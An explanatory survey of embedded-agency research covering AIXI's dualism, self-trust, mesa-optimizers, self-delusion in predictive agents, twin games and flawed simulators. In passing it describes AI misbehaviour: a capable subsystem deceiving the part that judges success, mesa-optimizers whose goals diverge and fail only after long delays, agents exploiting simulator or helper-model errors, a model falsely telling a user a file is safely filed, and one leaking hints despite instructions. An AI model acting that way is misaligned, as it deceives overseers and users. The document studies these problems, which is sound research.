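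An agent can predict well relative to its list of hypotheses without ever settling on one of them. Suppose an upload succeeds half the time, and the agent has only two hypotheses, a success rate of 40% and one of 60%. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. The agent is 98% sure of the 60% rate whenever successes lead by ten, and 98% sure of the 40% rate whenever failures lead by ten. Over an endless run both keep happening, so its beliefs never settle. Demski and Garrabrant add that the known results about how well AIXI acts, as opposed to predicts, all assume realizability.

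Self-reference makes the problem harder, because a prediction can change what it predicts. If builders will see a map of a road's future route and build the road to prove the map wrong, no map can be accurate. Players of rock-paper-scissors are in the same position if each can predict the other, and the solution in game theory is for them to choose at random. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano generalised this solution in 2015 with "reflective oracles", which answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. A reflective oracle answers at random wherever a definite answer would contradict itself. An agent with such an oracle can include other agents of its own kind in the possible worlds it considers. This approach solves part of the problem, and Wyeth and Hutter think it deserves more attention, but the agents still need unlimited computing power.

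A physical agent has limited computing power, so it may know the rules of its world without knowing what follows from them. For example, someone can know the rules of Conway's Game of Life and the whole starting grid but have no idea what the grid looks like after a million steps. Ordinary probability theory can't represent this ignorance, because it gives every logical consequence of a certainty a probability of 1. There is no simple fix, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no computable set of probabilities can agree with all the consequences of a rich enough mathematical theory. In 2016, Garrabrant and others proposed an early alternative called logical induction, which requires only that no quickly computable betting strategy can exploit the agent's beliefs.

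### Trusting a successor

An agent made of ordinary parts can improve itself or build something better. It then has to trust a reasoner whose decisions it can't predict in detail, because predicting them all would make the improvement pointless. People trust their future selves in a similar way when they plan a driving route without planning each turn of the wheel. For such an agent, a future self is one more object in the world, so keeping its own goals stable and building a trustworthy successor are much the same task.

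Löb's theorem blocks the obvious way for an agent to approve a successor that reasons as it does. Suppose an agent carries out only plans that it has proved safe, and its successor will follow the same rule with the same logic. The agent would like to prove that whatever the successor proves safe is safe, so that it can approve the successor without checking each plan. For a plan whose safety is the sentence P, that means proving □P → P, where □P means that P is provable. By Löb's theorem, an agent that can prove □P → P can also prove P, so it could prove every plan safe, including disastrous ones. Demski and Garrabrant call this the Löbian obstacle.

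Looser forms of trust have their own problem, which is that an agent can put off a task forever. Suppose an agent must press a button once, on any day it likes. It trusts its future self to press the button tomorrow, so it doesn't press it today, and it reasons the same way every day. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2014) reports that Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares found this endless postponement in a model based on formal logic. Researchers have partial solutions to both problems, but only for limited kinds of agent, such as ones that aim for a good-enough result.

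These results are exact, but they assume an agent that bases its trust on proof. Demski and Garrabrant's other worry about successors doesn't depend on that assumption, because it concerns the goal the successor is given. A builder can state a goal only approximately, and hard optimisation finds the places where the approximation fails. A quantilizer is a partial remedy. It picks at random from the best fraction *f* of a set of actions the designers trust on average. If the average error in scoring those actions is *c*, the expected overestimate is at most *c*/*f*. With an average error of 0.02 points, that limit is 0.2 points when choosing from the top 10% and 2 points when choosing from the top 1%. The bound is a theorem, but somebody still has to supply the trusted set and the value of *c*. A quantilizer also has no specific reason to build successors that are quantilizers.

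### Parts that work against the whole

The fourth difficulty arises inside a single agent. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent with two parts. The first forms beliefs, and the second chooses actions that will lead the first to believe the agent is succeeding. If the second part becomes much more capable than the first, the easiest way for it to do this is to deceive the first. They concede that this sketch is crude, and a realistic version begins with a subgoal. For example, an agent that builds houses may need a part that works on stairs, and that part should pursue its goal only as far as the stairs serve the house.

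Designers can perhaps manage the parts of a system they write themselves, but parts produced by search are harder to manage. Machine learning searches a huge space of programs for one that scores well, and that program may itself pursue an objective. Demski and Garrabrant call such a program a mesa-optimizer. Its objective only has to match the designers' on the examples used in the search. Evolution is the precedent they cite. It selected for reproduction but produced people, who want many other things and sometimes use contraception.

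Testing can't rule this out in the worst case. Consider all programs of a given length that print only ones and zeros, where a zero stands for catastrophe. Some print ones for a very long time before their first zero. To be certain that a program is safe, an observer who can only watch its output has to wait as long as the slowest of these takes to print a zero. That time grows with program length faster than any computable function. The result is correct, but it applies to arbitrary programs and an observer who can't read them. Demski and Garrabrant say that this toy problem would be easy for someone who could examine the code. How often training produces a program that fails only after a long delay is an empirical question.

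### Agents computed by their environment

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, went furthest in formally placing the agent inside the world. They began by moving the agent's code and memory into the environment, which can rewrite both between steps, while an outside device still runs the code. Even this step rules out a universally best agent, because for any agent there is an environment that detects its code and gives it a reward of 0 at every step, while giving every other agent a reward of 1.

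They then removed the outside device, so that the environment runs the agent as well. The value of an agent with a given past becomes

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

Here π_t is the agent's entire code and memory at time *t*, and ρ gives the probability that the environment turns one version of the agent into the next. A utility function *u* scores the history so far, and γ_t sets how much step *t* counts. There are no separate actions or observations, because whatever the agent does or learns is a change in some bits. The best agent is the starting program with the highest value among those up to a fixed length.

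Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life. The agent is a square patch of cells containing a pattern called its "heart". Utility is 1 for each step the heart survives, and moving patterns from outside can destroy it. Suppose one starting patch survives each step with a probability of 0.9 and a better-defended one with 0.99 (invented numbers). Without discounting, they last 10 and 100 steps on average, so the second is the better agent. To survive even longer, a patch might have to sense approaching patterns and dodge them. It might even drift away from its original cells, and then the boundary between agent and environment would no longer be fixed.

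This treatment avoids the five-and-ten problem, but it leaves the agent nothing to choose once the world is running, because the environment computes everything the agent does. Only the programmer makes a real choice, before the world starts. Demski and Garrabrant object that the theory therefore measures an agent from the standpoint of a superintelligent designer outside the universe, when they wanted an account of reasoning from within it.

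Wyeth and Hutter accept that the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) locates the gap in ρ. AIXI has a rule for forming expectations from what it observes, but Orseau and Ring offer no equivalent, because their framework assumes nothing about what an agent observes. They say openly that they lack insight into ρ, and therefore into the universe. The complaint seems fair, because the equation can rate a rock as readily as a robot and gives no guidance on how to build a robot.

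### Whether the view from outside is good enough

Demski and Garrabrant worry that developers will build powerful systems while confused about what an agent is, and that work on capabilities alone won't clear up the confusion. They describe their work as an informal survey and don't link each puzzle to a failure of a real system. For example, they don't expect future machines to take five dollars instead of ten because of Löb's theorem.

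Cole Wyeth, in *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI*, grants that AIXI is dualist and argues that a small modification could probably fix or at least patch the problem. Humans survived for thousands of years while believing that their minds were separate from their bodies. Evolution had patched the problem, for example with pain, and engineers could likewise penalize damage. AIXI can also learn some facts about its own body indirectly. If tampering stops its limbs from following its commands, that failure is an ordinary regularity in the environment, which AIXI can learn to predict.

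Wyeth also answers an argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who suggested that AIXI would study physics, conclude that its computer produces its actions, and decide that its own choices make no difference. It would then act erratically, basing its decisions on far-fetched worlds in which its choices did matter. Wyeth replies that AIXI receives its actions as given input, so "I chose this" always explains them perfectly and requires no bits, and no physical explanation can be simpler. A related criticism is that AIXI couldn't bargain with someone who can read its code. Wyeth compares this to a doctor who will treat a patient only if a brain scan shows a particular pattern, a test most people would also fail.

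The comparison with pain is the most persuasive of these points, and also the most troubling. Pain works because evolution shaped it through the deaths of many animals. A designer who relies on a similar fix has to know in advance which kinds of damage to penalise, and changes to a program may not resemble injuries.

Wyeth's complaint that most criticisms of AIXI are too informal to check is better supported. When Wyeth and Hutter tried to make these criticisms rigorous, they proved a failure for a variant that also predicts its own actions, but the proof required an adversary to pick those actions. AIXI's best-established defect, which is unrelated to embeddedness, is that its behaviour depends heavily on the choice of the universal machine *U*. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. With a bad choice, AIXI can expect disaster from every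 action but one, repeat that one forever and never discover its mistake.

Wyeth observes that the standard training of language models doesn't address embeddedness at all, yet many people expect agents built on these models to reach general intelligence. If they're right, people can build very capable systems without first solving the philosophical problems. Demski and Garrabrant could agree, since human brains evolved without anyone understanding these problems. The disagreement is about whether people can trust such a system without a theory of embeddedness, particularly once it changes itself. Wyeth accepts that AIXI doesn't help with self-improvement.

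*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which the dualistic approximation already causes practical problems. Standard reinforcement learning treats everything outside the agent as an environment with fixed rules. When that environment contains other agents that are also learning, the rules keep changing, and those agents may be predicting what the first agent will do. The approximation is worst when the agents are copies of each other. Two instances of one base model will tend to make the same decision in the same situation, but an agent that treats its own choice as separate from the world cannot use that fact.

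## Predicting one's own actions along with the world

A language model predicts the next piece of a text, whoever wrote the earlier pieces. When it works as an agent, the text contains both its own commands and the computer's output, so a single probability distribution covers actions and observations. AIXI instead takes its actions as given and predicts only what follows them. Predicting both lets an agent use its own choice as evidence, for example about what a copy of it will choose, but also allows a mistake that standard reinforcement learning avoids.

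An agent can update on its own action in two ways. If it conditions on the action, it treats the action as evidence about whatever caused it. If it intervenes, it treats the action as set from outside, so the action carries no information about its causes.

### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the mistake with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model learns from recordings of this game, which show the box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew. Let θ be the box with the prize, *a* the box the player opens and *o* the result, which is +1 for the prize and −1 for the frog.

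When the model only observes the expert, it predicts perfectly. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, the model correctly predicts the prize with certainty.

Now the model plays in the expert's place. It samples a box from its own prediction and gets box 1. If it conditions on that pick, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\theta{=}1 \mid a{=}1) = \frac{P(a{=}1 \mid \theta{=}1)\,P(\theta{=}1)}{\sum_{\theta} P(a{=}1 \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)} = \frac{1 \times \tfrac12}{1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12} = 1$$

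The model now assigns probability 1 to a prize. It would have done the same had it picked box 2, yet the real chance of a prize is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. In the recordings, the pick and the prize went together because the expert knew θ. The model picked without that information but still treats its pick as if the expert had made it. θ is a confounder, a hidden factor that influences both the action and the result.

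The remedy is to intervene. The notation do(*a*) means replacing the expert's rule for choosing a box with some rule *Q*(*a*) that doesn't depend on θ. The same calculation then gives

$$P(\theta{=}1 \mid \mathrm{do}(a{=}1)) = \frac{Q(1) \times \tfrac12}{Q(1) \times \tfrac12 + Q(1) \times \tfrac12} = \tfrac12$$

$$P(o{=}{+}1 \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = \sum_{\theta} P(o{=}{+}1 \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta) = \tfrac12$$

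The model still conditions on what it finds in the box, because that observation comes from outside the model. A frog in box 1 shows that the prize is in box 2.

Intervening correctly requires knowing what causes what, which the recordings alone don't show. Suppose a host waits for the pick and then puts the prize in the chosen box. The recordings would look the same, but the pick would determine where the prize is, so do(*a*) would give a probability of 1.

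Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids this problem. It treats the action as an input that selects a distribution over results, so the probability of the action itself doesn't matter. The problem arises when designers build an agent from predictions of what an expert would do.

### Losses that raise confidence

Over many steps, the delusion can outweigh the evidence against it. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice between five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert chooses the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The model is given all these numbers, but not which machine is best.

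Suppose the model picks machine 3 and wins nothing. If it conditions on its pick, the pick multiplies the odds that machine 3, rather than any one rival, is best by 0.6/0.1 = 6, and the loss multiplies them by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. The odds therefore double, and the probability that machine 3 is best rises from 20% to 33% despite the loss. Each further loss on the same machine doubles the odds again. If the model instead treats its pick as an intervention, only the loss changes the odds, and the probability falls to about 8%.

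Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty rounds for each method. With conditioning, the model settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs. In one of those two, it chose the same bad machine nineteen times and won only five of the twenty rounds. With intervening, the model explored for a while in all three runs and then mostly chose the best machine.

In a language model, θ can be any information the original writers had that the model lacks. Suppose the tidying model was trained on recordings of office workers who had the paper originals in front of them. When it reaches "scan_0417", which could equally be the invoice or the photograph, it guesses and moves the file to the invoices folder. That command then becomes part of its input. In the recordings, the workers who typed such commands were right, so the model now assigns a high probability to the file being an invoice, and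 may tell the user that the invoice is safely filed.

The correction concerns only the words that the model wrote itself. Take a conversation in which the user supplies a first word *u*, the model answers with *m*, and the user adds *v*. The two ways of updating give

$$P(\theta \mid u, m, v) \propto P(\theta)\,P(u \mid \theta)\,P(m \mid \theta, u)\,P(v \mid \theta, u, m)$$

$$P(\theta \mid u, \mathrm{do}(m), v) \propto P(\theta)\,P(u \mid \theta)\,P(v \mid \theta, u, m)$$

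The second line leaves out the factor for the model's own word, *m*. The model therefore has to treat the same word differently depending on who wrote it, which it cannot do if its input doesn't mark who wrote each word.

According to Ortega and colleagues, conditioning on one's own actions causes no delusion if there is no hidden confounder, and the effect should be negligible if the observations reveal enough about the task and the expert's intentions. In the folder example, a model that opens the file before moving it has the information the workers had, so both ways of updating give the same answer. The danger of delusion is greatest when observations are ambiguous and the agent can't gather more.

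They also propose a way to train a model to intervene. During training, the model acts, and an expert who knows θ then reveals what the expert would have done at that point. The loss depends on the probability the model gave to the expert's action. Ordinary prediction is enough for observations.

This method needs an expert on hand, and Ortega and colleagues left open how to learn from recordings alone. Once the model departs from a recording, the rest of it no longer applies. Another recording that begins with the model's action may come from a game with a different θ, so collecting more recordings doesn't help. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) reports that later methods for a fixed hidden context also rely on an interactive expert or simulator. The paper extends the problem to hidden factors that change during an episode and that even the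 expert only partly knows.

### Retraining on what really happened

The player's identity can also be the confounder. The agent then chooses as if someone less competent will make its later moves. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) call this predictor-policy incoherence in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*.

One example is a card game with three rounds, in which the player chooses a diamond or a heart each time. Choosing three diamonds always gives a reward of 1. Starting with a heart gives the same reward half the time, whatever the player chooses next. Any other sequence gives no reward, so the best plan is to choose three diamonds.

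A model learns from players who choose at random, and its designers then condition it on winning, so that it acts as the winners did. After starting with a diamond, a random player completes the set only a quarter of the time. The share of winners who started with a diamond is therefore

$$P(\diamondsuit \mid \text{win}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac14}{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac14 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12} = \tfrac13$$

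So the model starts with a heart two times out of three. The prediction behind this is correct for random players, but the model doesn't play randomly. If it had started with a diamond, it would have finished perfectly, because every winner who started that way chose diamonds to the end.

Retraining the model on its own winning games removes the error. After the first round of training, its diamond starts always win and its heart starts win half the time, so each further round doubles the odds of starting with a diamond. The probability of a diamond start rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that this process converges to an optimal policy in any finite, fully observed task that ends with a reward of 1 or 0, provided the first policy gives every action some chance.

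This seems to contradict Ortega and colleagues' warning that a model relearning from a corpus full of its own text will only confirm its delusions, but the data are different. A corpus of the model's own unchecked claims contains no results from the real environment. In the retraining that Douglas and colleagues describe, the model supplies the actions and the real environment supplies the results, so the data include games in which an uninformed player opened a box and found a frog.

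Douglas and colleagues tested the idea with a padlock controlled by fifteen switches. The first ten digits of the code are always the same, and the last five vary from game to game. The experts in the training data know the whole code, so a small transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) learns to treat any switch a player has flipped as correct. The researchers used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match, to measure the gap between the model's probability that the lock was open and the truth. Fine-tuning on the model's own games, with failures labelled as failures, cut the gap from 1.39 to 0.18. The model's success rate hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because it still had no access to the code. A model trained only on random play succeeded just 0.05% of the time, so the expert recordings were useful despite the delusion they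 caused.

In a second experiment, a model with 2.68 million parameters played noughts and crosses against a random opponent. When it moved first and was conditioned on winning, its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.83 after two rounds of fine-tuning on its own games. But its measured incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which establishes only that incoherence vanishes in the limit, but it leaves open whether reduced incoherence explains the better play.

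### Tests on larger models

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that text in their own history strongly affects large language models. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) examines long sequences of simple steps, such as looking up numbers and adding them to a running total. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarises the earlier paper's main result for Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters: errors in the history caused further errors, and larger models were also affected. Prompting models to check earlier work didn't fully solve the problem. Showing Gemma3 12B only its most recent turns reduced the effect, but this works only on tasks where older turns don't matter. The effect disappeared when the Qwen3 models used their thinking mode, in which they reason at length before answering.

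This pattern resembles predictor-policy incoherence. A page full of mistakes suggests a careless human author, who will probably make more. But the arithmetic task has no expert with hidden knowledge, so the experiment doesn't test the frog problem itself. The repeated errors could also have other explanations.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a more direct intervention, in which researchers interrupted a model's reasoning about a move on a grid and inserted one sentence. The sentence was phrased as the model's own second look and named the model's second choice as the correct move. It changed the model's preferred move every time when the model had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases when that probability was at least 0.95. Control sentences indicated that the content mattered more than the extra length. The inserted sentence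 gave no new information about the grid, so the model was treating a bare assertion in its own voice as evidence. Since the researchers wrote that assertion, the experiment doesn't show how often a model misleads itself when no one intervenes.

The expert with hidden knowledge can now be another language model. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes a model that received hints drawn from earlier successful runs, so that its behaviour could help train a student model to work without them. The first model mentioned the hints despite instructions in its prompt never to do so. A student that imitates such text might learn to write as if it had hints too, which would repeat the frog problem. Its designers can still correct this by letting the student act without hints and scoring the real results.

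### Joint AIXI and the environment that repeats the action

These experiments concern particular models and training data. Wyeth and Hutter studied the more basic question of whether an ideal learner could understand its environment at all while predicting its own actions. Their model was joint AIXI, a version of AIXI that uses one distribution for the whole history.

Each of its candidates νᵢ predicts the actions as well as the percepts, where a percept is an observation together with its reward. Let *h* be the history so far, *a* the agent's latest action and *e* the next percept. The agent's prediction is

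$$\xi(e \mid h a) = \sum_i w_i(ha)\,\nu_i(e \mid h a), \qquad w_i(ha) = \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(ha)}{\xi(ha)}$$

Joint AIXI differs from AIXI in the second formula, where a candidate's weight depends on how well it predicted *a*. The agent's own action therefore changes its beliefs about the environment. Joint AIXI then plans its actions to get the most reward according to ξ, which means it conditions on its actions, while AIXI intervenes.

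Suppose an agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives the same number as its reward. AIXI can predict these rewards because one of its programs copies the action and is always correct. The total probability that AIXI gives to the correct rewards therefore never falls below that program's starting weight.

Joint AIXI has no such guarantee. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, the total probability Joint AIXI gives to the correct rewards falls to zero, so it never finishes learning to expect a copy. A candidate that predicts the rewards badly can still gain weight by predicting the actions well, so the actions keep distorting the weights even though the percepts are trivial.

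Normalising the probabilities fixes much of this. As in AIXI, some candidates stop producing output, so the probabilities of the next symbol can add up to less than 1. Normalisation divides each probability by their sum. For example, if ξ gives 0.6 to the correct reward and 0.01 to the wrong one, the corrected probability of the correct reward is 0.6/0.61, or about 98%. Wyeth and Hutter prove that with this correction, the predictions approach certainty in every deterministic environment the agent considers, whatever the actions are, as long as the interaction never ends. So the uncorrected agent's lasting error is to expect the history to end, rather than to expect the wrong reward. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to environments with randomness, but the question is open.

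In the proof of the negative result, an adversary chooses the actions, and no computer program could generate the resulting sequence. Wyeth and Hutter consider this worst case because joint AIXI's policy is harder to compute than any of its candidate hypotheses, so none of them describes the agent accurately and it has no guarantee of predicting its own behaviour. They don't know whether the agent would ever produce such a sequence. If it settled on always choosing 1, the best action here, the history would be very simple and ξ would learn to predict it. The theorem therefore leaves joint AIXI without a proof of good behaviour, but doesn't show that it behaves badly.

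### Agents that can predict themselves

Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps its beliefs about the environment separate from its beliefs about its own policy. It updates the first from percepts and the second from actions. It can't make the mistake in the frog problem, because its choice doesn't affect its beliefs about the boxes. For the same reason, it can't learn about a copy of itself from its own choice.

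Self-AIXI looks only one step ahead. It picks the action with the highest expected return, assuming it will then behave as it predicts. Each choice can improve a little on the predicted policy, and Self-AIXI then updates its prediction to match. Catt and colleagues proved that under certain assumptions, this process leads to the same behaviour as AIXI's full planning. One assumption is that Self-AIXI's actual policy is among the policies it considers. They didn't show how to meet this condition, but other researchers later did so with reflective oracles.

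A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than *q*?" If the probability equals *q*, the oracle may give either answer. A program can therefore query the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, so the program outputs 1 exactly half the time.

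Reflective AIXI is the version of AIXI that uses such an oracle. A computer can approximate the oracle with answers that eventually become correct, though nobody can tell when they have. Wyeth and Hutter consider the ability to approximate it this way an advantage over AIXI. They find it unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself, because it still has unlimited computing power.

### Beliefs about universes that contain the agent

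Meulemans and colleagues drop the separation that Self-AIXI keeps. In their framework, Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence, agents hold beliefs about whole universes. A universe λ is a distribution over complete histories that describes both how the agent acts and how everything else responds. The agent's prediction ρ is a weighted average over many such universes, and the agent updates the weights after every action as well as every percept.

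Accurate prediction depends on a condition called a grain of truth. If υ is the true universe, there must be some constant *C* > 0 such that

$$\rho(h) \ge C\,\upsilon(h) \quad \text{for every history } h$$

An agent meets this condition if the true universe is on its list with a weight of, say, 1/1,000. Meulemans and colleagues show that its predictions of the entire future then converge, with probability 1, to the true probabilities. The environment's rules don't have to stay fixed, so the result covers worlds in which other agents are learning.

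The condition is hard to meet because the true universe includes the agent, and the agent's behaviour depends on its list. Suppose two players have each left the other's strategy off their lists. If player 1 adds player 2's strategy, player 1's beliefs change, and so may player 1's own strategy. Correcting player 2's list to include that new strategy can then change player 2's strategy in turn. The players need lists that stay complete once agents start using them. Meulemans and colleagues build such lists with reflective oracles and with a new construction, the reflective universal inductor. Both require all the agents to share an oracle, and neither can run on a real computer.

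A second condition, a grain of uncertainty, requires every possible history to have positive probability. Without it, the agent could condition on an action it was certain not to take. That calculation is undefined, and it underlies the five-and-ten problem.

### Playing against a copy

The twin prisoner's dilemma shows what these beliefs change. An agent plays a single round against an exact copy of itself, and each must cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Meulemans and colleagues use these payoffs for the agent:

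| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Let *p* be the probability that the copy cooperates if the agent cooperates, and *q* the probability that the copy cooperates if the agent defects. The expected payoffs are

$$\text{cooperate: } 2p \qquad\qquad \text{defect: } 3q + (1 - q) = 1 + 2q$$

Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by its effects. The agent's choice has no effect on the copy, so *p* = *q*, and defecting is always worth exactly 1 more. Both players reason this way, so both defect and each gets 1. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what the agent should expect after learning that it has taken that action. An exact copy makes the same choice, so *p* = 1 and *q* = 0. Cooperating is then worth 2 and defecting 1, so both cooperate and each gets 2.

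For imperfect copies, the formulas imply that cooperation is better on the evidential view only if *p* − *q* is greater than 1/2, so a slight resemblance isn't enough.

The agent may not know in advance that it faces a copy. Meulemans and colleagues analyse a repeated version in which each player cares only about the current round. Both players start by assigning probability α to the other being a copy and 1 − α to its being drawn independently from a list of policies. Here, *p* − *q* equals the agent's current probability of facing a copy. Suppose α = 0.3 and that, against an opponent that defects in the first two rounds, half of the listed policies defect in the first round and a quarter defect in both.

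1. In the first round, the probability of facing a copy is 0.3, so both defect.
2. A copy was certain to match that choice, while an independent player had only a 50% chance of matching it. The probability rises to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.46, and both defect again.
3. After two matching rounds, it is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.25) = 0.63. Both cooperate, and they continue to do so in every later round.

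The result depends on the agent's starting beliefs. If a quarter of the policies on the list would defect forever against a defector, an agent that starts with α at 0.2 or below never finds matching defections convincing enough, so it defects forever. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a high α, because a universe with two identical agents has a shorter description than one with two different agents. They also prove that weighting universes by simplicity, as AIXI does with its programs, always creates some link between an agent's beliefs about itself and its beliefs about the world, but the proof doesn't establish that this link is strong enough in any particular game.

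Meulemans and colleagues see a parallel with foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current AI agents. Foundation models also predict actions and observations together, using conditional probabilities that don't easily allow interventions. Many deployed agents share a base model, so awareness of their similarity might help them coordinate with little communication. But foundation models learn by making small adjustments to their weights on batches of separate episodes, rather than by exact Bayesian updating over one continuous lifetime. It is still unknown whether this training can produce the same foresight. The convergence proofs cover particular kinds of planner and don't extend to step-by-step reasoning in words. Any practical approximation will also probably lack a grain of truth.

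### When an action is evidence

In both the frog and twin examples, an action goes together with a hidden fact. In the recordings, the pick went with the prize because of what the expert knew, and the model acts without that knowledge. But the twins' choices go together because the same program produces both, and that program is still running when the agent decides. Treating an action as evidence is therefore sound when whatever linked actions to facts in the past also produces the present action.

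An embedded agent with a grain of truth can discover which case it is in. Suppose it plays the box game repeatedly, with the prize in a new random place each time, and its picks are in fact blind. It gives 90% probability to universes in which its picks are an expert's and 10% to universes in which they are blind. After its first pick, it expects the prize with probability 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, when the true probability is 0.5. But experts never find frogs, so the first frog rules out the expert universes, and from then on the agent expects the prize half the time. Conditioning misled the original model only because it had no hypothesis in which its own picks were blind. Retraining on real results is another way to supply that hypothesis.

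Meulemans and colleagues accept that intervening is correct for an agent separate from what it models, but they regard conditioning as more natural for an agent inside its universe. Defenders of causal decision theory can reply that the agent can't affect its copy's choice, and that defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the copy chooses. This reply has a weakness when the copy is exact and deterministic and receives the same input, because it relies on a comparison with outcomes that can't happen.

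The reply is stronger for real language models, which usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose two instances of a model each cooperate with a known probability of 0.7 and make their random draws independently. One instance's choice is no evidence about the other's, so *p* = *q* = 0.7. Even on the evidential view, cooperating has an expected payoff of 1.4 and defecting 2.4. With shared weights, one agent's choice is evidence about the other's only while the agent is uncertain about its own policy, or if the random draws are linked.

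The agent's record also does not show what would follow from actions it never takes. Suppose two agents always cooperate. Each may believe that if it defected, the other would too, which makes cooperation the best choice, or that the other would cooperate anyway, which makes defection better. Their record of cooperation fits both beliefs equally well. Meulemans and colleagues deal with this by specifying in advance how the agents' policies depend on each other, information that the record does not contain.

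In harsher environments, the same gap can trap an agent, much as a badly chosen universal machine can trap AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy and environment, there are beliefs that make the policy look optimal, because the agent takes any departure from the policy as a sign that it lives in a bad universe. Trying other actions at random would expose the false belief, but some could permanently disable the agent.

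## Learning and planning inside a simulator that makes mistakes

An agent can try dangerous actions safely in a simulator, but what it learns depends on whether the simulator's predictions are right. A planner or training algorithm favours plans that score well, including those that do so because the simulator overrates them. The simulator's mistakes therefore do more harm than they would if they affected good and bad plans equally.

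### Why the best-looking plan is usually overrated

Suppose the tidying model considers *N* plans that are all worthless, so the true value of each is 0. The simulator scores each plan with an independent error from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores are right on average, but the model picks the plan with the highest one. That score averages about 1.5 for 10 plans, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000, and the chosen plan is still worth nothing. For any *N*, the average is at most

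$$\sqrt{2 \ln N}$$

The overestimate therefore grows slowly, but it keeps growing as the search widens.

More search can also make the outcome worse. If we add one good plan, which the simulator models accurately and correctly scores at 1, a single worthless plan will outscore it 16% of the time. At least one of ten worthless plans will outscore it 82% of the time, and at least one of a hundred practically always will. The search tends to favour the plans that the simulator models least accurately, because their scores vary most.

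Search still pays when plans really differ. Let the true values have a standard deviation of τ around 0 and the errors one of σ, both normally distributed. The expected true value *v* of a plan with score *v̂* is then

$$\mathbb{E}[v \mid \hat{v}] = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,\hat{v}$$

With τ = σ = 1, the best of 100 plans scores 3.5 on average and is worth about 1.8, which is still much better than a random plan. If the errors are three times as large, the best plan scores 7.9 and is worth 0.8. Averaging four simulator runs per plan would halve the errors, but only if the errors are independent across runs. A model that wrongly predicts that moving a file never overwrites another will probably make the same mistake in all four runs.

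Long rollouts make the problem worse because each prediction builds on the ones before it. If a simulator gets each step right 95% of the time, independently, it gets all of a ten-step rollout right only about 60% of the time. *WoVR* (2026), a study of robot policies trained on predicted video, identifies the central difficulty of such training as errors that accumulate over a rollout and that the policy can exploit.

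How much damage an error does depends on how the agent uses the prediction. A planner like RAP can carry out one action and plan again from the real result, so a mistake may lead to only one bad step, though the planner can't undo a step like overwriting a file. If the agent trains on the prediction instead, the mistake becomes part of the policy's weights and is rewarded again on the next task. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues more generally that a main system is more likely to exploit a "helper" model that supports it when the helper's output is the signal that trains the main system, and when the main system is more capable or has more computing power. Exploitation is less likely when the main system pursues a goal largely independent of the helper's output.

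### How accurate the simulators are

*EnvSimBench* measures the errors one step at a time. Its 400 test cases come from 167 small software environments, such as a booking system or a fund manager's records. In each case, a language model receives the complete current state, a tool call and the tool's code. It must predict the message the tool returns and every change to the stored data. Running the same call in ordinary software gives the correct answer.

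Seven large models from several companies, all with their reasoning modes off, predicted the state almost perfectly when the call changed nothing, but far less accurately when it changed something. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the predicted state exactly matched the real one. The last column is for a 4-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on about 6,000 examples from other environments.

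| Number of changes | Seven large models | Small fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36–72 | 80 |
| 2 | 8–28 | 36 |
| 3 | 24–36 | 44 |
| 4 | 6–30 | 40 |
| 5 | 0–4 | 2 |
| 6 | 0–8 | 8 |

The difficulty depends on more than the number of changes. Blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar makes ten changes, but they all follow one pattern, and models handled them well. Checking a one-time password makes only five changes, spread over three records. None of the seven models predicted all five, although six returned exactly the right message.

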